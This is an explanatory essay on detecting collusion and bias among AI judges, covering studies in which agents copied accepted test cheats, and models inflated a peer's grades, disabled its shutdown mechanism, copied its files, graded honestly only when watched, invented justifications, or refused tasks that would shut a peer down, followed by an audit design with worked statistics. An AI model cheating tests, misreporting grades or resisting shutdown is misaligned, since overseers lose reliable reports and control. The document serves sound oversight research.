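Agents can also misreport together without agreeing to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. The rules forbade writing code just to get past a test. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the fault.

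When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 of these agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The other OpenAI models in the study also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

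This is coordination but not collusion, because the agents had no agreement and gained nothing from one another's cheating. Among AI judges, the same behaviour would produce the same cluster of shared false reports as collusion. An organiser could tell the two apart by randomly choosing which judges see earlier verdicts, as Vaid did with submissions.

The cheats were much easier to detect than to explain. Vaid's program flagged suspicious code, and LLM readers who did not know the experimental condition checked every flag. They confirmed 78% of the flags in the first experiment and at least 99% in the next six, after Vaid revised the program. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents doing the work. But 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats still cheated, although nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected.

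The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which false proofs spread through a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents influence one another or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem for OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board, because the agents were unlikely to have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

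### Raising a peer's marks

The recall figures from committees don't show how often a detector would catch colluding judges. A committee makes one decision after a discussion, while judges may mark hundreds of answers without communicating, so the organiser has far more verdicts to test but less conversation to read. Coalition advantage is also hard to apply to grading, because it requires knowing which agents to suspect and what each could have earned, which would require gold labels.

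One set of experiments did involve grading. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), eight models worked with another AI agent whose shutdown depended on their actions. The researchers never told the models to protect it. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, describes the two scenarios that tested whether models would raise marks. In one, the model grades a financial report on a scale from A to C. The report shows steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers the peer's shutdown. In the other, the model scores 20 of the peer's answers, which are bad enough to put the peer below the score it needs to avoid shutdown.

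Models raised marks to keep a peer above the threshold, but the study's most striking figures are for other behaviour. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files to another server in up to 97%. The "up to 99%" in the study's abstract is the maximum across several kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often models inflate grades either.

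The replication covered five of the models and confirmed that they generally protected a peer more when they had worked well with it before. The size of the effect was less stable, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, misbehaviour rates did not differ significantly between the human and AI peers, which suggests that the cause is not loyalty to other AI systems.

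A judge that spares a peer in this way misreports alone, so the earlier test for an exchange of favours would probably not detect it. Spot checks might also miss the raised scores, since Kahn reports that some models graded accurately when they believed people were watching and raised scores when they did not.

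## How would an audit of one model family grading another be designed?

Researchers who stage collusion know which agents took part, but an auditor of a working panel does not know which agents, if any, are colluding. The auditor can still use the experiment proposed earlier, in which the same judge marks the same answers again after one fact about the contest changes. The scores should shift towards whoever now benefits if the models are colluding, but stay the same if they only share a blind spot.

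Suppose the auditor suspects that the Birch judge inflates its scores for Ash's candidate. As before, the scores for Ash, Birch and Cedar are invented for illustration.

### Judges, answers and gold labels

The audit needs three reference judges, about as accurate as the Birch judge, from families that have no candidate in the contest. Each candidate answers 600 questions, and all six judges mark every answer. The auditor then compares the pass rate the Birch judge gives Ash with the rate the reference judges give it, allowing for differences in leniency. The auditor uses a high result to choose which pair to experiment on.

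At this stage, the judges should not see the candidates' names or one another's verdicts. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* found that seeing other agents' responses moved different judges in opposite directions.

Favours are easiest to hide on borderline answers, so the auditor should include plenty of these answers. One way to find them is to run a pilot and look for answers on which the reference judges disagree. Selecting answers by the Birch judge's own marks would bias the test.

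The experiment can detect a change in scores without gold labels, because each answer serves as its own control. But the auditor needs gold labels to know whether extra passes went to wrong answers, and statistics computed without them can be misleading. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was almost the same for the model's verdicts (0.522) as for the gold verdicts (0.523), which contain no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Comparing the model's verdicts with the gold labels showed that it accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

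Before any judge sees an answer, the auditor should fix the exact messages, the pairs to test, the threshold for a flag and the treatment of missing verdicts. Missing verdicts may not be random. In Zhu's test, 30 of 210 responses had no usable verdict, and all 30 came from three questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows how to make such commitments checkable. Before each stage, the researchers froze their prompts, settings and analysis code and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later edit could be detected. They also listed the 17 amendments they made.

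### How often does a judge disagree with itself?

A judge can change its verdict even when its inputs stay the same, so the auditor has to measure this noise first. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run with identical instructions. The temperature was zero, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, but the outcome still changed on 21.2% of prompts, for example from a win to a tie. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

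Reruns changed 43% of the outcomes that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but only about 5% of those with a clear winner. Judges are therefore least consistent on close calls, where favours are easiest to hide.

To find out how much a new instruction matters, Yorke subtracts this noise:

excess = share of outcomes that differ between two conditions − average share that differ when each condition is repeated.

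Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes. Rerunning each of the two conditions changed about 20.2% on average, so the excess over noise was 6.7 points. The noise also depends on the judge's output format. When the judge gave a verdict without reasoning, reruns changed 5.6% of outcomes, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. An auditor who chose that format for its consistency would lose many of the distinctions that might reveal a favour.

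The order of the answers also affects grading. In the four-family panel of Awuni and colleagues, judges chose whichever answer came first 77.8% of the time. In *Agents-as-Peers*, where 12 models scored one another out of ten, the model whose answer always came first scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random. An auditor who always showed Ash's answer first could mistake this order effect for favouritism, so the order should vary.

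The auditor should also alternate the conditions instead of running one this week and another the next, because a developer may update a model in between. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that the original researchers on peer preservation reran Gemini 3 Flash with their unchanged code and got different results from their published ones.

### Changing one fact at a time

In the experiment, the Birch judge marks the same answers from Ash and Cedar under five conditions, each of which changes one fact. Only Ash is competing for the prize, so the marks given to Cedar's answers measure how the messages affect the judge's marking in general.

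| What the auditor tells the Birch judge | Ash answers passed | Cedar answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 60.0% | 51.0% |
| The author's name | 61.0% | 51.5% |
| Also that Ash's score counts towards a prize | 63.5% | 53.5% |
| Also that the Ash judge is marking work from outside the contest | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| That the Ash judge is marking Birch's answers instead | 69.0% | 54.5% |

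The earlier formula for R, a difference in differences, gives the effect of each change:

D = (Ash's pass rate after the change − before) − (Cedar's pass rate after the change − before).

Naming the author gives D = (61.0 − 60.0) − (51.5 − 51.0) = 0.5 points. The prize also gives 0.5 points, because the judge became more lenient towards Cedar as well. Putting the Ash judge on the panel has no effect. When the Ash judge can repay a favour, D is (69.0 − 64.0) − (54.5 − 54.0) = 4.5 points.

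This calculation assumes that an honest judge would respond to the message equally for both candidates. That assumption could fail if Ash has more borderline answers than Cedar. The reference judges have nothing to gain from the Ash judge's role, so the auditor can test the assumption by giving them the same answers and messages. If their average D is 0.5, the Birch judge's excess is 4.0 points.

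Whether 4.0 points is convincing depends on the noise. Suppose 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts change on an unchanged rerun, in either direction equally often. The standard error of one judge's D over n answers per candidate is then

√(2 × 0.10 / n),

or 1.8 points for 600 answers. Subtracting the average of three reference judges raises it to 2.1, so the excess is only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96. Running every condition four times and averaging would halve the standard error, if the noise is independent between runs, and the same excess would be 3.8 standard errors.

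Reruns are less useful for checking whether a verdict is right. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that voting among repeated samples from a judge adds little when the errors are correlated. Averaging the runs does not remove an error that the judge makes in every one.

A regression can estimate all these effects together. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a Bayesian version that estimates the graders' biases along with the answer to the main research question. This version gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when a panel has only a few judges.

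### Honest judges respond to these messages too

A change in scores alone does not show collusion, because researchers have found similar changes in judges that had no partner. Chae and colleagues followed their blind experiment with one in which ten models scored the same selections twice, once labelled as the judge's own and once as another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and all ten judges gave higher scores with it. The actual source of a selection had no detectable effect.

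The direction of the effect can also depend on the criterion. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. An auditor who checked every criterion and reported the most suspicious one would often find something. Showing models' real names may also let reputation affect the scores. In *Agents-as-Peers*, showing them raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

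Statements about the stakes can make judges more lenient towards every model. Gupta and colleagues told judges that low scores would lead to a model's retraining or permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. They expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter. But on the two safety benchmarks, all three judges flagged fewer responses as unsafe on average under every message, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. A judge in a contest might also become more lenient without favouring Ash.

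In their safety results, Gupta and colleagues counted 58 of 72 combinations of judge, message, dataset and response type as showing leniency, but this overstates the evidence. The 58 include about ten with no change, and the binomial test they used treats the 72 combinations as independent even though many share the same baseline verdicts. The effect was generally largest for borderline responses, and on a third benchmark DeepSeek-V3 became stricter towards refusals. Ash's and Cedar's answers should therefore be similar in quality and type.

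The closest evidence on reciprocity comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which found that models protect a peer more after good cooperation. The models learned of this cooperation from a record that gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten, and they sometimes protected uncooperative peers too. A record of past cooperation doesn't promise future repayment, so these results may reflect something like gratitude or sympathy. An auditor should keep the history the same in every condition and vary only whether the Ash judge can return the favour.

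### Hiding the author

Removing a name may not be enough if the Birch judge can recognise Ash's style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether small edits could prevent recognition. Five models answered questions about long passages, giving a choice and their reasoning. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, and Mahbub and Feng examined the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

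The researchers replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their work and chose the right answer more often. But the edit might have worked by making the judge's answer worse, since the competitor's answer was unchanged. To check this, the researchers showed the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges' preferences changed much less than those of judges marking their own work. OpenAI's o3 model found little effect on quality, and human raters judged the original and edited versions of 500 examples to be equally good.

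A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style, instead made the judge recognise and prefer its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once there was no difference in style. A bias that survives paraphrasing in an audit may therefore be a shared mistake rather than collusion.

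Rewriting can also change scores for reasons unrelated to authorship. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers preferred versions of papers with more confident wording, even though the scientific content was the same, and that the difference often changed a decision to accept or reject. The auditor should therefore have a model from outside the contest rewrite every candidate's answers, and have the reference judges mark both versions:

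effect of hiding the author = (Birch judge's score for Ash's original answers − for the rewritten ones) − (reference judges' score for the originals − for the rewritten ones).

If the Birch judge's pass rate falls from 64% to 59% after the rewriting and the reference judges' falls from 60% to 58%, the effect is 3 points, the difference between the two drops. The auditor must also check that the rewriting hasn't corrected or introduced mistakes. Mahbub and Feng did this for computer programs by confirming that each restyled program gave the same test results as the original.

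If hiding the author removes the extra passes, the Birch judge was probably responding to Ash's identity or style. The auditor still needs the reciprocity test to tell a favour from an ordinary preference.

### How many answers are enough?

For the initial comparison of the Birch judge with three reference judges, the smallest lift the audit can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √[(1 + 1/3) / n],

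where σ is the standard deviation of the marks and n is the number of answers each judge marks. The constants give the test a false positive rate of 5%, counting errors in both directions, and a power of 80%. With 600 answers and a standard deviation of 0.4, the result is about 5.3 percentage points. Pass-or-fail marks have this standard deviation when 80% of answers pass. If only 60% pass, it is 0.49 and the smallest detectable lift is 6.5 points.

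This treats the judges' marks as unrelated, although they mark the same answers. If any two judges' marks have a correlation of r, part of the variation cancels out and the detectable lift is multiplied by √(1 − r). The average correlation between judges in *Agents-as-Peers* was 0.61. With r = 0.6, the detectable lift falls to 3.3 points.

Clustering has the opposite effect. If the 600 answers are three answers to each of 200 questions, a judge that scores one answer generously may do the same for the other two. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between the differences on the same question, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For three answers and a correlation of 0.5, it doubles, so the 600 answers provide only as much information as 300 independent ones.

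| Design, with a standard deviation of 0.4 | Smallest detectable lift |
|---|---|
| 600 questions, judges' marks unrelated | 5.3 points |
| 600 questions, judges' marks correlated at 0.6 | 3.3 points |
| 200 questions with three answers each | 4.7 points |
| Same 200 questions, testing all six pairings of three families | 5.9 points |
| Same 200 questions, testing all 42 pairings of seven families | 6.9 points |

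The last two rows use the Bonferroni correction and count each direction separately, since Birch may favour Ash without Ash favouring Birch. Detecting a lift of 4.7 points while testing 42 pairings would take more than twice as many questions. Adjusting for the judges' leniency adds noise.

These figures are realistic. Awuni and colleagues had 582 observations for each judge-candidate pair, from 194 prompts with three opponents each. Their 95% confidence intervals for single families were about ±2.7 points, which corresponds to a smallest detectable lift of about 3.9 points.

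An auditor can test many pairings more efficiently by splitting the work into two stages. The initial comparison covers all of them, and the experiment then tests only the most suspicious one, on fresh answers. Because the experiment uses new data, its threshold needs no correction for the earlier tests. However, this design will miss a pact too small to stand out in the initial comparison.

Gold labels will usually cost more than computing time, which is unlikely to be the main constraint. *Agents-as-Peers* collected 55,440 scores under each of three conditions, and all the judging took 9.4 hours.

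### What to do after a flag

The auditor should first collect more gold labels, starting with the answers that changed from fail to pass when the Ash judge could repay a favour. Many of those changes will be noise. If 10% of verdicts change on a rerun, about 30 of the 600 would change from fail to pass by chance, and a five-point rise in the pass rate would add about 30 more. The auditor should compare the share of wrong answers in this group with the share among answers that change to a pass when the judge is rerun under the same conditions.

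Labels may also show that a judge's errors are concentrated in a few criteria. In Zhu's test, five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. If a flagged judge's extra passes come from a few badly worded criteria, rewriting those may be enough.

The judge's written explanation is a poor reason to dismiss a flag. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro, trying to keep another agent above its shutdown threshold, invented elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do tasks that would shut the other agent down. An auditor should record a refusal as a missing verdict, because counting it as a fail would make the judge look strict.

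It makes sense to replace a judge that errs too often or whose scores keep changing with who benefits, but a newer model is not necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and successive releases of MiniMax's models, and only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version to the 4-billion one brought a robust improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends testing a replacement on a fixed set of answers before it marks anything important. If the new judge can't tell good answers from bad ones, the organiser should not use it. If it ranks the answers differently from the old judge, earlier work needs to be marked again. Adding or subtracting a constant is enough only if the new judge is simply more lenient or severe.

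The organiser can also exclude the pairing without proving intent, so that the Birch judge no longer marks Ash and the Ash judge no longer marks Birch. In a panel of three, if judges can't mark their own families either, this leaves the Cedar judge alone to decide the scores of both its rivals. The reference judges, which have no candidate in the contest, should then mark all three candidates.
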